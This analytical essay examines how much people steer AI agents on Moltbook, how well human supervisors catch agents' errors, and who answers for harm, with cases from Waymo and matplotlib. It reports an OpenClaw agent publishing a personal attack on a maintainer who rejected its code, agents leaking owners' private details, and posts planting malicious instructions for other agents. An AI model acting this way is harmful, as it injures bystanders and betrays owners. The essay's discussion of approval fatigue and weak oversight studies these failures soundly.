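People can also post at very regular intervals if they use a script. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up about 32 percent of all comments in the first ten days. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person ran all four. The timing test ignores comments, but it would classify a person who published spam posts on a timer as autonomous.

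An independent check could have shown how much these errors matter. The researcher had a language model rate every post for signs of human influence, such as advertising or a forced "as an AI" manner, and also classified the owners' accounts on X. Each signal had an association of only 0.04 with the timing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researcher infers that the signals capture different aspects of behaviour. That may be right, but it means they can't confirm the timing results. The researcher also had no set of posts whose true origin was known. The 54.8 percent is therefore best read as the share of classified accounts that posted irregularly. People probably caused much of the irregularity, but nobody has measured how much.

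### What a regular schedule hides

Even a perfect timing test would detect only prompting at run time. Suppose an owner writes in SOUL.md that machines are an oppressed class and should found a church. If the software agent then preaches every four hours, the test will classify it as autonomous, although the owner wrote every belief it expresses. The agent would also count as autonomous under Johnson and Verdicchio's definition of run-time autonomy.

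The experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows how much configuration can change. Over one week, each of their thirteen software agents went through about 400 sessions, one every 20 minutes. Five of them used the same model and the same files except for SOUL.md:

| SOUL.md | Average words per post or comment | Contradicting phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (speak rarely, with certainty) | 9 | 3 |
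| Mirror (agreeable, reserved) | 84 | 8 |
| OpenClaw's default | 92 | 11 |
| Contrarian (argumentative) | 122 | 33 |
| Explainer (helpful, talkative) | 261 | 11 |

All five agents ran on the same schedule, so the schedule can't explain the difference between 9 words and 261. The researchers tested only one agent per file, and it isn't surprising that a model writes less when someone tells it to speak rarely. But outsiders can't read the file, so they might easily mistake the Contrarian's quarrels for a disposition the software developed by itself.

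The shared HEARTBEAT.md also included instructions for behaviour that looks social. Each software agent was supposed to answer comments on its posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested it, and follow any account it had upvoted several times. If an analyst found what looked like friendships forming between these accounts, they would be partly a result of these instructions.

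People can also influence their software agents through ordinary use. OpenClaw users talk to their agents, give them work and let them read documents, all of which may affect what the agents later post. Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 software agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. On 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were weak (0.02 to 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match), so an owner's tweets would be a poor guide to any particular agent's posts. The resemblance is unlikely to come only from owners who posted by hand, because 32 of the 37 correlations remained after the researchers removed the 2,142 accounts with a timing coefficient above 1.0.

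They think everyday use is a more likely explanation than deliberate configuration. In about half the pairs, the software agent had no public biography, and 33 of the 37 correlations held among those pairs too. Pairs that were alike in one respect also tended to be alike in others. But an owner can leave the biography empty and still fill in SOUL.md, where a single line such as "write the way I do" could produce resemblance in many respects at once. Separating the two explanations would require the private files.

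### Owners who keep adjusting

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, published in September 2026, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues reported what owners say they do with their software agents, based on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of another 53 people. They first selected agents that were active on a regular schedule. Their criteria differ from those of the timing test, but these are the accounts that an outsider would be most likely to think run by themselves.

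About 94 percent of the surveyed owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. More than half had supplied their own material. Someone who studied only the posts would miss the people reconfiguring the agents between runs.

The researchers wanted to know why some software agents keep writing varied posts while others become repetitive. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between the posts an account wrote in a week. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. The software agents averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users.

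One owner whose agent's posts had stayed varied talked with it about many subjects, including books that had influenced him. Another started with food affordability, then broadened the agent's subject to finance when it kept responding to the same things. By contrast, an owner who used his agent for promotion "didn't really care too much" about what it posted, as long as the posts got upvotes and weren't flagged as spam.

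In the survey, 39 percent of the owners of more varied agents had most recently changed the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 percent of the other owners. They did not change the set-up significantly more often. The sample was small and unusual, since the survey covered only agents whose posts were distinctive and fewer than a fifth of the invited owners gave usable answers. The study also can't show that the changes caused the variety. Some owners may have written posts themselves, and Moltbook does not record whether they did.

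Six owners passed questions to their software agents and returned the answers. One agent wrote of its owner's influence that "the shape is his, but the voice is mine". Lai and colleagues rightly treat such answers with caution, because an owner's configuration also shapes what the agent writes about its owner.

### What people did not direct

People influenced practically every account on Moltbook, if configuring a software agent counts as influence. But owners didn't determine everything their agents wrote. They usually chose the character and the subject, and the model generated most of the words. 10a Labs uses the term "delegated agency" for software that carries out a person's instructions while also reacting to posts the person has never seen.

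Software agents also developed some patterns that their owners had not asked for. Among the agents that Lai and colleagues followed, posts became less varied over the first four weeks, by about 0.013 a week on the distance scale. Owners noticed the repetition, and one complained of "a complete loss of individuality" after his agent gave identical replies to different posts.

The accounts had little real conversation with each other. In the data from the timing study, only about 1 percent of the links between accounts ran both ways, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that the figure was 4.1 percent in another dataset, and that its analysts classified 88.8 percent of comments as shallow. This finding is more secure than the stories about religion and consciousness because it doesn't depend on deciding which accounts had human help. Design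 may still partly explain it, since a software agent that has to comment on the newest posts will keep encountering unfamiliar accounts.

The timing study also reports that human influence halves with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, based mainly on the length of the messages. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two replies later. In threads started by autonomous accounts, it fell from 113 to 22. Because the drop is nearly the same in both groups, the figures mostly show that replies are shorter than posts.

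*MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 accounts over a month, describes better examples of behaviour that may have developed on the forum. Accounts posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then moved further from their stated personas. Early hostile comments made later replies in the same thread more hostile, though accounts seldom escalated a quarrel and tended to stop replying instead. The effect of upvotes is ambiguous, because an owner who sees a post succeed may ask the agent for more. The spread of hostility within a thread is harder to attribute to owners, because many of them would have to be following the same argument.

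Software agents can also spread one person's instructions to machines that belong to others. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and judged 18.28 percent of them harmful. Most of these were in a category for manipulative rhetoric, which 10a Labs admits may be too broad. About 1.5 percent of all the posts (3,378) contained explicitly malicious material, such as attempts to steal passwords or to get software agents to run commands on their owners' computers. Whoever wrote these posts chose the attack. If another person's software agent followed the instructions, its owner would have supplied the access without choosing how it was used, and might not know that anything had happened.

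Software agents also posted their owners' private information without any attacker being involved. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 percent of the software agents in their sample had posted personal information about their owners that was not in the agents' public biographies, including details of their jobs, health and finances. The owners had given the agents access to this information, but most presumably did not want it published.

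## Do the people who supervise software agents notice when something is wrong?

A Moltbook owner could stop a software agent from publishing private details only if they noticed in time. Companies that rely on a person to catch a software agent's mistakes have the same problem. In experiments, most people missed the planted bugs and dangerous commands they were supposed to catch, although the results varied widely with the task, the person's skill and the timing.

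### The work that automation leaves to people

The problem is older than software agents. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and a human operator stood by for emergencies. She argued that this arrangement undermines itself, in roughly these steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, including faults that nobody foresaw.
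2. The operator stops practising. Manual skills fade, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people retain such knowledge by using it.
3. The operator loses track of the plant's current state. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency doesn't allow for that.
4. Very little happens for long periods. Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour.
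5. When the automation fails, the plant is probably in an unusual state. The operator now needs more skill than before and has less.

An alarm can monitor the system, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice can't fix. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

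Her paper is mostly argument, and a chemical plant differs from a programming project. A developer can usually leave a software agent's code unused until there is time to read it, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. The third step should therefore matter less for code. Checking decisions is probably a bigger problem, because software agents write code faster than people can read it.

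### Approving every command

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions.

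Experienced users interrupt the software more often than new users do. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the software run and step in when necessary. On this reading, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience. But experienced users may instead be supervising less. Their more frequent interruptions don't rule this out, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have less need to interrupt.

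Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who trusted the tool from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, in which case the comparison between newer and experienced users is partly between different kinds of people.

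Anthropic's other figures have similar limits. On average, a person appeared to be in the loop for 73 percent of tool calls, but the share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so staff probably intervened less because less went wrong. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that both Claude and the user missed could count as a success.

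Claude Code also stops to ask its user questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions make supervision easier when the model detects its own uncertainty, but they can't help with mistakes it doesn't detect.

None of these figures includes the errors that users missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provided a first estimate. Users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone proves little, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. More tellingly, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, although people can also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

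The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. But testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the drop.

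The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claim that the check resists malicious instructions.

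According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. In many sessions, therefore, some actions ran without a person's approval, even though the tool asks for it by default.

With the new default, an automated check reviews each action and returns control to the user after it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. This looks like the first two of Bainbridge's steps, because the user is left with the hardest decisions and gets less practice at making the easy ones.

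### Bugs that pass the tests

Errors in finished code can be harder to see than a dangerous command, which is at least visible in the prompt. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose initial code the researchers controlled. In two tasks this code was correct, in two it contained a bug that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

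In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. If a member had paid $40 and received $40 back, the program would show a balance of $40 instead of zero. A participant who tried this case would see the error, but one who tried only a cancelled charge would not, because the program handled those correctly.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking they can be seen to do, such as running the program with new inputs. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect.

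Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Both rounds (71 tasks) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
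| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it (two by another route) | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Almost all the participants did some extra checking. The most common reason they missed the defect was that their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the coding agent to review its own work. In five cases the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A manager who counted checks would have concluded that supervision was working well.

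After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, detection rose from 28 to 51 percent. No more people checked, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. The improvement may have come from feedback or practice, since nobody did a second round without feedback. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

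A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because only six people contributed to it, but it fits Bainbridge's expectation that people stop monitoring a machine that has been working well.

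Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with software agents, however, made no detectable difference. Anthropic's experienced users may therefore not be better at catching errors, since people may get used to a tool without learning where it fails.

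The 39 percent depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose, because detection ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose software agent rarely fails. But they had little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more in a serious task.

### How developers supervise at work

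For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 professional developers, most of whom used software agents daily. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. Some skimmed summaries for anything odd. When developers didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the result. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line and reported that "they looked legit".

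Such shortcuts are often sensible. One participant lets a software agent "run wild" when building a demonstration, while another reads and approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system. Good tests provide evidence that code works, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show that the shortcut fails when nobody has tested the requirement that the code violates.

The interviews also show that much of the supervision happens before a run. Developers listed files or actions that were off limits, drafted plans with the agent, and divided the work into pieces small enough to review. They rarely watched the agent work. This may be because small tasks finish quickly and because stepping in didn't help much. A developer who tried to redirect a run could not get it back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A count of interventions during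 runs would miss much of this work, as it would for the Moltbook owners who kept adjusting their set-ups.

Reviewing the finished code was hard because developers understood code less well when they hadn't written it. One developer needed quite a bit of time just to change a font size. After each revision, they had to review the code again in case the software agent had changed something else. Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators who no longer control the plant themselves. She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which later generations won't have. Most of the 17 developers had at least seven years of programming experience, so they still had such skills.

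Interviews can't show how many errors these developers missed. Twelve of the developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants were giving software agents fairly small tasks. As people delegate longer tasks, watching an agent work may become more useful, and reviewing the result will take more work.

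### Taking over from a chatbot

In customer service, a supervisor has much less time. The average chat on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, lasts under eight minutes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran there in August 2024. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise a software agent that answered standard enquiries, while they handled all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. The researchers used data from 680,676 chats to compare how the two groups' results changed between the first and second halves of the month.

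Only about 6 percent of the chats were standard enough for the software agent. Their average duration fell by about 15 percent, and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not significantly more likely to return with the same problem within seven days. The supervisors' other chats got slightly faster, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

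Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they wanted. An algorithm also handed them chats when a question was too difficult for the software agent (a technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional one). The researchers compared each kind with similar chats that the other group of workers had handled alone. They quote their logarithmic estimates of duration as if they were percentages, but the table uses the exact conversions, so an estimate of −0.646 becomes a 48 percent drop.

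| What happened | Share of 11,069 supervised chats | Duration | Customers who returned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation by the algorithm | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation by the algorithm | 8.6% | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

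Technical escalations worked well because they came early, when a worker could still answer the question that the software agent couldn't. Emotional escalations tended to come later, after the customer had become annoyed. Workers seemed to try less hard in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations, and they did less to seek information or offer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason is learned helplessness, in which people reduce their effort because they believe it won't change anything.

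This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "experiment" implies, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not which customers became angry. The researchers matched chats on characteristics such as issue type, but this can't identify customers in the other group who would have become equally frustrated. Unhappy customers would probably have given a human lower ratings too, so the 0.93-point drop may overstate the damage. Pay could also have reduced effort, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves, but Alibaba paid them by volume for chats they supervised.

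Workers took over unprompted in only about one chat in eight, and the algorithm prompted them first in more than half. They may not have overlooked trouble in all the others. When nobody took over, customers gave much lower ratings but did not return more often. The researchers think customers may have disliked the software agent's style. If so, a supervisor looking for wrong answers would have found nothing to correct, even though the customer was less satisfied.

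Supervisors also have limited attention. Taobao's workers typically had about three chats open at once. Those in the supervising group switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, which may explain why those chats improved, but they may have paid less attention to the chats they were supposed to supervise. In *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI*, another study of customer service shared between people and AI, Chen, Yang and Fu (2026) found that each one-unit increase in multitasking delayed replies by 1.7 seconds and worsened customers' mood by about 1.1 percent.

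Alibaba could employ people only to supervise. They might step in sooner, but they would gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems, as Bainbridge would predict. They would also spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed, and Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, asks "Who wants that?" in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

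### Whether a person improves the result

Taobao's technical escalations worked because people could do something that the software couldn't. Older research suggests that this often determines whether a person helps. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (October 2024) announced a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), according to the abstract in The Living Library.

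This is a demanding comparison. Suppose a person gets 70 percent of cases right, an AI system 90 percent, and the two together 85 percent. The person does better with the AI, but the combination still counts as a loss because the AI does better alone. As *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises the results, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Someone who overrules a more accurate system will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

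The experiments cover tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, and they predate today's software agents, so a company can't use them to estimate how many errors its supervisors will catch. But they are evidence against assuming that a result must be more accurate because a person was involved. A company may still want a supervisor for other reasons, such as refusing a task that the software could do well but shouldn't do.

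### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than the experiments, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the current design of software agents contributes to this. A user has to pursue a goal while supervising software that produces plans, explanations and results faster than the user can read them. Users respond by approving these quickly. Over months, they also do less of the underlying work, and so lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

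The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may train models on users' approvals, and tired users are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training could therefore favour such summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

One of the three alternative views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, while a software agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that the technology is changing too fast for people to catch up. The second round of *Looks Fine to Me* gives this view some support, since people who saw their results became better at catching defects. But users at work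 seldom learn which errors they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second view, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one. Better displays also can't help an employee who is exhausted or unqualified. A third view is that supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences can't replace supervision if users prefer answers that discourage them from checking.

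The case is strongest for fatigue, which fits the falling detection rate among Anthropic's testers. It is weaker for lasting loss of skill, because the testers' decline happened within one session and *Looks Fine to Me* also measured a single session. For software agents, the evidence of lasting harm is mostly self-reported. A firmer answer would require following the same supervisors for months and testing them regularly without AI.

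Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as breaks, job rotation, and planting known errors in a software agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. A company would therefore have to plant errors sparingly, and could tell supervisors afterwards which ones were tests. It would learn how often its supervisors catch errors, a figure that few organisations that advertise human supervision have published.

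Without that rate, knowing that a human supervises a system rules out almost no result. Suppose a company truthfully reports that a person approved or refused each of 100,000 commands, of which 100 were dangerous. At the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, that person would have stopped about 14 of the dangerous commands. The report would be equally true if they had stopped all 100, or none. Analysing the supervision would require finding out what the person could see, how long they had to decide, whether they could still change the outcome, and how many errors they missed.

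## Who is affected, and who answers for harm?

When a supervisor approves a dangerous command or overlooks a bug, someone else may suffer the consequences. Taobao's customers could at least give the software agent a low rating, but a robotaxi company never asks for a rating from a road worker who has to jump out of its car's way, because the worker isn't a customer.

### People the performance figures miss

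In value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, designers consider two groups of people. Direct stakeholders interact with a technology or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In a hospital with electronic records, the doctors who type into them are direct stakeholders and the patients are indirect ones. For a robotaxi, passengers and remote assistants are direct stakeholders. Road workers are indirect ones, as were the children boarding the school bus in Austin.

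Direct stakeholders may not have chosen the technology. The internet provider's employee who took a call from one of Muse's human callers dealt with the service directly but had never signed up for it.

Companies tend to measure what they deliver to users, such as completed trips and short waits. This makes commercial sense because dissatisfied users, unlike pedestrians, can switch to a competitor. But such figures reveal harm to other people only if it also affects a user. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) mentions small delivery robots that struggled to cross busy roads and trapped wheelchair users in the path of oncoming vehicles. A delivery company's figures might show such an incident only as a late delivery.

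### Why California barred Waymo from its freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both regular service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

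Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too. It had already halted them in California once that year after safety problems, as Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A Waymo spokesperson emphasised that nobody was injured on Highway 101 and that the cars hit nothing. That matters, but it would also be true if the workers had been away from the site or had run out of the way. Three cars are also very few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but the rate that concerns a road crew is the share of robotaxis reaching a closure that drive into it. If three out of ten do, that rate is 30 percent, however many miles the fleet covers elsewhere.

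The DMV's reasoning is closer to the road crew's. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective actions, and an incursion counts whether or not the car hits anyone.

The ban may also harm people outside the cars, because some of Waymo's passengers will now travel with human drivers, who have a worse record of serious crashes. But that record doesn't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars are safer beside road works.

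The DMV restricted the permits of the company that runs the cars, without needing to find out which engineer or remote assistant had made a mistake. The company now has to show that it has fixed the problem.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a software agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's accounts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the change, and the agent published an attack on him.

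In a series of blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for his decision. Matplotlib requires a person in the loop for new code, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than making the change himself would have taken. According to Willison's note of the same title (2026), the software agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

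Shambaugh was a direct stakeholder because he had to deal with the software agent's code, although he had not chosen to use the agent. The beginners were indirect stakeholders. If he had accepted the change, one of them would have lost a chance to learn without ever hearing of MJ Rathbun. In the end nobody got that chance, because the maintainers decided the gain in speed was too fragile to be worth the effort.

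The software agent's owner wanted to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. A count of accepted changes would have recorded one refusal and left out the 1,100-word attack. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations he had never written, and later admitted they came from an AI tool.

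The owner came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reprints, they write that they gave the software agent very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words. They had told it to blog frequently, and when it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

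The owner also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions not to stand down if it is right and "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it instructs the agent to attack anyone. The owner doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit its own description, so the agent may have written part of its own configuration.

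Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the software agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The activity data supports the first possibility, since he reports that the attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which would be hard for one person to keep up. But the owner could still have sent the agent a message during those eight hours. For the last possibility, he cites an estimate that people were behind 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook. That figure seems to come from the timing study, which measured irregular posting, not human authorship.

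Shambaugh considers exactly how the attack came about less important than people think, because either way somebody can now produce personal attacks easily and without being traced. That view is reasonable for preventing the next attack but less helpful for judging the owner, because ordering the attack would have been much worse than failing to read it.

### The responsibility gap

If the owner's account is true, nobody decided to attack Shambaugh. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will increasingly cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

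1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the instructions establish who has control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are a necessary part of how it works.
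4. The manufacturer therefore can't predict or control what the machine will do in a given situation. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias adds that people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. The gap will therefore grow unless morality and law change.

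His best-known example is AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog. He imagines an advanced version that tries different ways of walking and learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the flat, runs into a small child and injures them. Sony didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Johnson and Verdicchio reply that Matthias has hidden the people involved. If designers give a robot the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power, they should also give it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that releasing a robot that can harm people "is a human act", and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences.

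### Is releasing the machine enough for blame?

The specific point about obstacles is convincing, because Sony's designers would not need to predict the gallop to foresee that a robot moving around a home might run into a child. Courts have long made a similar distinction. In the British case Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an unexpected explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords decided in the boy's favour because the workmen could have foreseen that a child might get burned, even if they could not have foreseen the explosion.

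A manufacturer can take precautions without knowing how each machine will behave. Suppose Sony sold 100,000 galloping robot dogs, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in a year. Sony couldn't say which children would get hurt, but it could expect about ten injuries and decide whether to add a bumper, print a warning or cancel the product. Matthias rejects this kind of appeal to probability because, even if 97 percent of self-learning lifts run almost perfectly, there is no guarantee that a given lift will. He is right about the individual lift, but he concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The responsibility gap is therefore considerably smaller than the set of actions that nobody could predict.

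Johnson and Verdicchio's general principle goes too far in the other direction. Almost any product can harm someone, even a candle, and its release is always a human act. If causal involvement were enough for blame, designers who tested the dog for years would be as blameworthy as designers who never tested it. Blame also requires that someone could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take a reasonable precaution. Where nobody did anything wrong in that sense, Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. He gives an example involving an ordinary machine. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society bears the cost and blames nobody.

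Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look more threatening than it is. Somebody may still have to pay for the harm even if nobody is morally responsible for it. In Germany, where he worked, the keeper of a pet dog generally has to compensate anyone it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Lawmakers could extend the same rule to robot dogs without deciding whether anyone could have predicted that one would gallop.

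Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when many people each contributed a little. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that complexity makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Suppose a machine has five independent safeguards, and each stops half the failures that reach it. Only 1 failure in 32 gets past all five. If five managers each remove one safeguard, every failure gets through. Each manager doubles the risk, but together they multiply it by 32. Each could honestly say that doubling a small risk seemed acceptable, especially if they believed the other four safeguards were still there.

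In such a case it would be unfair to blame each manager for the whole harm, but someone may still be to blame. Somebody should have been keeping track of all five safeguards. If the company never gave anyone that job, its directors are responsible for the omission.

The matplotlib case involves fewer people. The owner probably couldn't have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular. But they had told a program to publish frequently and respond to people without asking first, and its configuration included an instruction not to back down. The owner could have foreseen that it would eventually publish something offensive, and could have read its posts before they went out.

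The owner's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse, because they knew about the attack by then, even if they couldn't have foreseen it. When the software agent reported the criticism, they told it to act more professionally, and they kept it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", although Shambaugh had already described the harm at length.

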